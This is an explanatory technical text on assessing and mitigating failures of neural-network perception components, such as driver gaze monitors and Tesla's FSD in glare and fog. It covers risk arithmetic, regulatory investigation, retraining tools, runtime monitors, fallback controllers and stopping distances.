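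Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the control loops in a system instead of from failed parts. The engineer lists each controller's possible actions and asks when it would be unsafe to omit an action, take it at the wrong moment, or continue it for too long or too short a time. For the monitoring software, one unsafe case is giving no warning while the driver looks away and the car is steering itself. The engineer then works out how this could happen. Based on the failure rule, one possible cause is that the network misread a shadowed face and gave the software the wrong information about the driver.

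STPA produces no probabilities, but it can find hazards that a fault tree leaves out, because it also covers parts that work as specified but interact badly. For example, a monitor may correctly detect inattention but sound its warning half a second before a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a team that applied STPA to a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases, the team found previously unrecognised hazards involving the people and institutions around the software.

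### How many failures does one condition account for?

Suppose the turned head and shadow occur together in 0.6% of driving. The network fails in 80% of these cases and in 5% of all others. These cases make up 10% of the test set because the engineers collected difficult images on purpose. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 cases of each kind. All the numbers are invented.

| | Real driving | Test set |
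|---|---|---|
| Cases with the condition | 600 | 10,000 |
| Failures with the condition | 480 | 8,000 |
| Failures without it | 4,970 | 4,500 |
| Overall failure rate | 5.45% | 12.5% |
| Condition's share of all failures | 9% | 64% |

The network is the same in both columns. An engineer who relied on the 64% in the test report would expect fixing the shadow problem to remove most failures on the road, but it could remove at most 9%.

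The largest cluster of failures may therefore reflect how the engineers chose their tests more than what happens on the road. Tests from a search for failures distort cluster sizes even more. Random simulator images cannot replace operational data either, because a simulator that draws head angles evenly from their full range will produce extreme angles much more often than drivers do.

The engineer does not have to discard the test results. If they record which images match the rule, the engineer can take the two failure rates from the test set and the exposure from recordings of ordinary driving:

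0.006 × 0.80 + 0.994 × 0.05 = 0.0545

This gives the correct overall rate of 5.45%, provided the test images in each group resemble the real cases in that group. If the engineers collected images of only the darkest shadows, the 80% figure will be too high for ordinary shadows.

### Failures in the condition and failures because of it

At the 5% failure rate for other driving, 30 of the 600 cases in this condition would have failed anyway. The condition therefore accounts for 450 of the 480 failures that occurred in it, and those 450 are 8.3% of the total. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how much of a disease they can attribute to an exposure such as smoking.

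The 5% rate may be the wrong comparison, though. Most other driving has neither the shadow nor the turned head, and a turned head may be difficult for the network even in good light. The engineer can check this by rerunning the 600 cases in a simulator with the shadow removed. If 20% of them still fail, 120 failures would have happened without the shadow, and the shadow accounts for 360 excess failures. The engineer should use that 360 when deciding whether better lighting in the car is worth the cost.

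### A small share of errors can be most of the danger

A gaze error matters much more when the driver is looking away than when watching the road. Suppose drivers look away in 5,000 of the 100,000 cases, including 500 of the 600 cases with the condition. The network then fails in 400 of those 500 cases and in 225 of the other 4,500. The condition accounts for 64% of the errors that could leave an inattentive driver without a warning, but only 9% of errors overall.

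The way the system uses the network's answers can have an even larger effect. Suppose the monitoring software goes wrong only if the network misreads three images in a row, and errors are independent from one image to the next. The probability of three misreadings in a row is 0.8³, or 51%, with the condition and 0.05³, or about 0.01%, without it. Across all driving, the condition accounts for 96% of these longer errors.

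Real errors are not independent in this way. Consecutive video images look almost the same, so an error outside the condition may also persist, and the true share would be lower than 96%. Still, software that filters out isolated errors does little against a shadow that stays on the driver's face for ten seconds, so engineers should calculate a condition's share of hazardous events as well as its share of wrong images.

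### How uncertain these estimates are

An estimate of exposure to a rare condition usually depends on a few observations of that condition. If an engineer checks 1,000 random moments of driving and finds the condition in six, the 95% confidence interval for exposure runs from about 0.2% to 1.3%. With the failure rates from the example, the condition could account for 3% to 17% of failures. The uncertainty is greater if the 1,000 moments come from a few drivers or one sunny month.

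A program could check far more footage, but its mistakes can distort the exposure estimate when the condition is rare. Suppose the condition occurs in 600 of 100,000 moments, and the program detects 90% of the real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the other moments. It would flag 540 real cases and 994 false ones, giving an estimated exposure of 1.5% instead of 0.6%. Someone has to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged moments to correct the estimate.

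If nobody has recorded how often two factors occur together, an engineer can multiply their separate frequencies only if the factors are independent. A turned head in 10% of driving and strong side light in 6% would then give an exposure of 0.6%. But if the light comes from the side in 30% of the moments when the head is turned, the true figure is 3%, five times as high. Fahmy and colleagues describe the right quantity to use, the probability of the shadow while the head is turned. When adding the exposures of several failure rules, the engineer should count a case that matches two rules only once.

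Failures that no rule covers are the hardest to estimate. In the example, 91% of failures on the road happen outside the known condition. Some of these may happen under conditions that the tests never included, which is why engineers following ISO 21448 evaluate unknown hazardous scenarios separately from known ones.

A long period without failures can put an upper limit on this remaining risk. If a system handles n independent cases without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For very safe systems, the required n is impractically large. Bloomfield and Rushby write that critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands (occasions on which the system must act). By this formula, showing that would take about three billion demands without a failure. They conclude that testing has to be combined with a thorough understanding of how a system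 works, but they consider such an understanding infeasible for learned components.

### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Regulators face the same problems with cars already on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car under the driver's supervision and uses only cameras to sense the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether this software works.

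NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a more detailed stage that can precede a recall. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

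In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In ISO 21448 terms, glare, fog and airborne dust are the triggering conditions. They activate two weaknesses: FSD misses the vehicle ahead, and the software that should warn the driver does not do so in time. NHTSA defines the alleged defect as the failure to detect and warn. This concerns controllability, because a driver who does not know the cameras are impaired has little reason to take over.

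Tesla began work on an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It apparently would have made no difference in the other six.

The nine crashes do not show how much more dangerous FSD is in poor visibility than in clear weather, because NHTSA selected only crashes where visibility was poor. NHTSA also believes that such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them all consistently.

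NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the missing numbers on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla has to state how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also has to report how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data for its detection software, and how often that software raised false alarms or missed impaired visibility. These answers could help establish how badly the system performs when a condition is present.

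Exposure is harder to estimate from the data NHTSA requested. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, which is enough to calculate crashes per mile with FSD on, but it did not ask for mileage by visibility. Without an estimate of how many of those miles were driven in glare, fog or dust, nobody can calculate whether the crash rate is higher in those conditions, or by how much.

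The investigation began only after people crashed, which is common in US car regulation. The National Academies note that NHTSA usually gets involved near the end of a vehicle's development, whereas the aviation regulator is involved from early on. Their committee wants manufacturers to show that such systems are safe enough before they are widely used.

The engineering analysis was still open on 6 August 2026, when NHTSA issued its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The memo gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including requests for details of every relevant crash and for the effect of each software change on the crash rate. The mileage figures were still due on 12 August.

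## Choosing repairs, operating limits and fallback behaviour

Engineers who know why a system fails can remove the weakness, keep the system away from the conditions that trigger the failure, or make the failure harmless. The best choice depends on the cause.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network | The input contains the necessary information, but the network has not learned to use it | Few training images show head poses near a class border |
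| Correct a setting | Another value prevents the failure without causing new ones | Apollo treats a slow car as stationary |
| Add a sensor | The existing sensor misses the necessary information | Low sun blinds a camera |
| Exclude the condition | Someone can recognise the condition and do without the system | A robot works only in a well-lit, fenced area |
| Detect the condition and fall back | The condition arises during operation, and there is time for a safe response | A shadow falls across the driver's face |

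An extra sensor helps only if it fails in different conditions from the existing one. A second camera would be affected by the same low sun, but a radar would not. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* recommends inspecting the failure clusters for major problems, such as a missing class, before retraining, and changing the network's design only if accuracy stays too low.

### Retraining on images that resemble the failures

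HUDD and SAFE, the two clustering tools, start with a large pool of unlabelled images and pick those that resemble known failures, so people have to label only a small part of the pool. HUDD picks images whose heatmaps are close to a failure cluster. It then duplicates some of the labelled images so that rare causes also get enough weight in training. SAFE assigns each image to the cluster with the nearest core point and prefers the images closest to those points. It selects this many:

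test set size × 0.3 × (1 − accuracy)

For the gaze network, this gives about 1,600 images. SAFE divides the total among the clusters in proportion to the number of pool images assigned to each, so a cause that is rare in the pool gets few images. Both tools add the selected images to the original training set, which should help preserve accuracy on other inputs.

SEDE, the rule-learning tool, instead generates 50 new images for each cluster, using random settings within the limits of the cluster's failure rule. The simulator supplies the labels. SEDE then retrains the network on these images, the real photographs from the earlier training and 5% of the original simulated images.

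The gains from SAFE and HUDD are much smaller when measured against retraining on randomly chosen images. SAFE raised the accuracy of six networks by 0.8 to 34.2 percentage points, but it beat random selection by only 0.5 to 5.3 points. HUDD beat random selection by 0.3 to 2.1 points. SAFE raised the head-pose network's accuracy from 44.1% to 69.6%, but random images alone raised it to 66.3%. The image pool for this network contained two faces missing from the original training set, which may explain most of the improvement.

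SEDE had a clearer advantage. The table shows average accuracy on real photographs over ten repetitions.

| Network | Before retraining | Random images | HUDD's images | SEDE's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

The paper's improvement of "up to 18 percentage points" is measured against the original IEE-Humans network. Retraining on SEDE's images beat retraining on random images by 14.1 points on that network, 11.8 on the other head-pose network and 8.7 on facial landmarks. Retraining on random images or HUDD's images made two of the three networks worse. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the simpler simulator rarely produces difficult images by chance, so easy cases dominated the retraining. The best head-pose network still misjudged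 30% of the photographs, so retraining alone would not have made it safe.

These gains may also be smaller on new images, because all three tools use failures in the test set to decide which images to add, and the researchers measured the improvement on the same test set. For SEDE, they also retrained each network three times and kept the version with the best test accuracy, although they did the same for the competing methods. An engineer should keep a separate set of images for the final check.

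### When a better test score means a worse network

The papers report overall accuracy, which can improve even if the network gets worse outside the failure clusters. In the invented risk example, drivers with a turned head and a shadowed face made up 10% of the test set but only 0.6% of driving. Suppose retraining cuts the failure rate in this condition from 80% to 20% but raises it elsewhere from 5% to 7%. The overall failure rate falls from 12.5% to 8.3% on the test set, but rises from 5.45% to about 7.1% on the road. This might still be acceptable if errors in this condition are much more dangerous than errors elsewhere, but the engineer can judge that only by measuring the two groups separately.

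*HUDD* (2022) presents retraining on observed errors as a way for engineers to show that they took measures to improve safety, as an earlier version of ISO 21448 encouraged. This is weak evidence unless they also show that other errors did not increase. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK nuclear regulator, warns that changes to training data should be expected to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. Engineers therefore have to repeat much more of the testing than after an ordinary software update. They should also check whether the old failure rules still apply, because the retrained network may fail under different conditions.

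### Operating limits that someone can enforce

If retraining does not work, the engineer can exclude the condition from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The limit has little effect if nobody can tell when the system has crossed it. Adelard points out that checking whether an image meets a lighting requirement is much harder than checking whether a number lies within a range. One solution is to choose a narrower domain that a program can monitor.

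For example, "no automated driving in glare" is hard to enforce. A car could instead switch off automated driving whenever the sun is low and nearly straight ahead, which it can calculate from its clock, position and heading. This limit would also switch the system off unnecessarily on cloudy evenings with no glare.

An operator who controls the site can also install lamps and a sensor that confirms the light is bright enough. This suits a warehouse or a nuclear plant better than a public road.

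### Turning a failure rule into a monitor

A failure rule can also become a runtime monitor, a program that checks for the condition while the system operates. Take the gaze rule "head turned more than 60 degrees and light angle above 45 degrees". Both angles are known in the simulator, but a car has no instrument that measures the angle of the light on the driver's face. It may get the head angle from another network that also fails in shadow. The engineer has to adapt the rule in four steps:

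1. Replace each simulator setting with something the car can measure. The difference in brightness between the two sides of the face might stand in for the light angle.
2. Adjust the thresholds for measurement error. If the measured head angle can be wrong by 10 degrees, the monitor should react at 50 degrees instead of 60.
3. Decide how long the condition must last before the monitor reacts.
4. Test the monitor on recorded driving, and count both the missed cases and the false alarms.

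Even a perfectly measured rule can cause many needless alarms. The network was right on 79.8% of the images that matched SEDE's weakest head-pose rule, so about four in five alarms would occur when the network was correct. SEDE also produced no rule for five of the 31 clusters, so those causes could not be monitored this way.

Measurement errors make this worse when the condition is rare. If the imperfect program from the exposure example were the monitor, it would raise 1,534 alarms in 100,000 moments of driving, and the network would be correct in 1,052 of those cases. The monitor would catch about 480 of the 5,450 failures, or 9%, because most failures in the example happen under other conditions.

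### Monitoring the network instead of the conditions

A monitor that checks for signs of error inside the network could catch failures that no rule covers. The simplest version reacts when the network's confidence is low. Adelard warns against treating such confidence values as probabilities or using them to calculate reliability. A network can assign high confidence to a wrong output, and a monitor that depends on the network's output may fail when the network does. Adelard also advises engineers not to rely heavily on current methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data.

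*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that translates a network's internal activity into concepts. A simple formula converts the tested network's internal numbers into those of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The monitor then compares pairs of concepts, such as whether "wheels" fits the image better than "wings", which gives each image a pattern of 324 yes-or-no answers. If the tested network classifies an image as a truck, the monitor checks whether the image's pattern is more like those of correctly recognised trucks or those of images wrongly classified as trucks.

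The reported results are hard to interpret. For individual classes, the monitor caught 50% to 100% of misclassifications and raised false alarms on 4% to 92% of correct answers. The total row lists 16.3% caught and 4.9% false alarms, while the paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%. An overall detection rate cannot be lower than the rate for every class, so these figures must come from different calculations or contain an error. The rates for individual classes are also uncertain because the network made few misclassifications, so some classes probably had only a handful.

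The monitor's results were more consistent on images that the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network. On four of the five sets of altered images, it detected 63% to 74% of them and raised false alarms on 5% to 21% of normal images. It detected only 9.7% of the fifth set, but the network still classified 96.3% of those images correctly, so most of the misses were harmless.

A monitor can also use CLIP to compare the camera image directly with a sentence, such as "a face half in shadow", so an engineer could look for a condition that no other sensor measures. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) illustrates the method with a NASA rover that has to follow a path to a traffic cone. For each image, the monitor judges that the rover is on the path, or has reached the cone, if the image's similarity to a matching caption exceeds 0.4. It then uses temporal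 logic to check the order of these events. The requirement has no deadline, so during the drive the monitor can confirm that the rover has reached the cone but cannot establish that it never will. A fallback for a rover that fails to reach the cone would therefore need a time limit.

The rover example includes no error rates, but there is reason to expect many errors in poor light. Hu and colleagues found that their version of CLIP classified only 14.8% of images correctly after changes such as altered brightness. CLIP also performed poorly on blur in the slice-discovery experiments. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too demanding to run on board, so their own monitor uses only the conversion formula during operation. A cheap light sensor is probably a better way to measure light levels.

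### Switching to a simpler controller

Detecting a problem helps only if the system has a safe way to respond, such as slowing down, handing over to a person or stopping. Engineers call a planned response to a known failure condition a contingency. The word has an unrelated meaning in Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a design called Simplex. A learned controller runs the system most of the time, and a monitor transfers control to a simpler, verified controller when it detects unsafe behaviour. They also want components to report "unknown" when they cannot give a reliable answer. If a gaze network reported "unknown" in shadow, the warning software could assume that the driver might not be looking at the road.

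Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Mosaic*, tested a switching design of this kind. A later version of the paper appeared in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2026. The 2023 version builds and uses its monitor as follows:

1. It records 20,000 simulated runs with random inputs.
2. It reduces each recorded state of the system to three numbers and divides each number's range into ten intervals, which gives a grid of cells. It marks a cell as unsafe if any state in it violates, or nearly violates, the safety requirement. A trained classifier then redraws the boundaries where cells mix safe and unsafe states.
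3. It counts how often each action leads from one cell to another. If an action in cell A led to cell B in 30 of 200 cases, the probability is 0.15.
4. During operation, it checks every five seconds whether the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within the next ten steps is above 80%. If so, it switches to a traditional controller.

The researchers applied this to nine AI controllers for cruise control, fuel injection and a chemical reactor. The table shows three of them. Safety is the share of time steps in which the system met its safety requirement, and performance is the share in which it met its target, such as the chosen speed.

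| Controller | Measure | AI alone | AI with monitor | Traditional alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, TD3 | Safety | 85.4% | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| | Performance | 94.2% | 96.1% | 64.8% |
| Cruise control, DNN1 | Safety | 51.1% | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| | Performance | 91.0% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Fuel injection, DNN2 | Safety | 78.6% | 70.0% | 71.8% |
| | Performance | 69.0% | 60.4% | 61.4% |

Switching worked as intended with TD3, making the car safer without reducing its performance. With DNN1, safety nearly doubled, but the combined system performed almost exactly like the traditional controller, so the engineer could have used that controller alone.

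In the fuel-injection test, the traditional controller was less safe than the network, so switching to it made things worse, and the combination did slightly worse than either controller alone. The safe and unsafe labels from the monitor's model matched the simulator more than 99.9% of the time, so the model was not the cause. Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the weak traditional controller. An engineer should therefore test the fallback in the conditions that trigger it before adding a monitor.

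The switching condition also seems too lenient for a real car. The AI stays in control even when the estimated chance of a violation is 79%. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 150 metres between checks.

### Will the car stop in time?

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when low sun blinds its camera. A stationary vehicle is 100 metres ahead. The total stopping distance is

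speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

If a fast monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the glare and the switch takes another 0.1 seconds, the car travels 18 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 metres, so the car stops after 93 metres. The table compares this with other designs. The delays and decelerations are assumptions, except for the five-second interval between checks.

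| Design | Speed | Delay | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast monitor, automatic braking | 30 m/s | 0.6 s | 93 m |
| Check every five seconds, worst case | 30 m/s | 5.1 s | 228 m |
| Fast monitor, driver takes over after four more seconds | 30 m/s | 4.6 s | 213 m |
| Fast monitor, automatic braking on a wet road (3 m/s²) | 30 m/s | 0.6 s | 168 m |
| Fast monitor, automatic braking at lower speed | 20 m/s | 0.6 s | 45 m |

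Only the first and last designs avoid a collision. Rain that degrades the camera image also wets the road and lengthens the braking distance, so engineers should calculate with the deceleration available in the triggering condition.

Engineers can also use the formula to set an operating limit. If fog reduces the distance at which the car can detect a stationary vehicle to 60 metres, the car with the fast monitor must drive no faster than about 23 metres per second (84 km/h). With a delay of 5.1 seconds, the limit falls to about 10 metres per second (36 km/h).

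### False alarms and the risks of falling back

A monitor that checks once a second and wrongly reacts to 5% of normal images would raise about 180 false alarms an hour if its errors were independent. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every two hours, but would add two seconds of delay, during which a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because consecutive images look alike and tend to cause the same error.

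False alarms can be dangerous as well as making the system less available. If the car brakes hard for no reason, the car behind may hit it. If the monitor only warns the driver, frequent false alarms may lead the driver to ignore it, a problem that Adelard also describes for plant operators. Stopping can be dangerous too, for example on a motorway in fog.

Handing over to a person is risky, but for many learned components, no simpler controller can do the same job. If an ordinary program could recognise pedestrians reliably, engineers would probably have used it. A handover is especially risky when the gaze network has failed, because the car can no longer detect whether the driver is watching the road. The car may have to slow down while it waits for the driver to respond.

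### Protection against causes nobody has found

Monitors for known conditions miss the remaining failures, which in the gaze example are 91% of failures on the road. Engineers therefore need a safeguard that limits what the system can do, whatever the cause of the failure. For example, they can restrict a robot arm's range of movement, or give a car an emergency brake that responds to radar even when the camera network detects no obstacle.

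Tighter limits are easier to check but remove more of the benefit of using AI. A car that never exceeded walking pace could tolerate many perception errors, but few people would want it. Limits should also not depend on the component that may fail. In the driver-monitoring case, the car could require the driver to respond to a prompt at regular intervals, even when the gaze network classifies the driver as watching the road.
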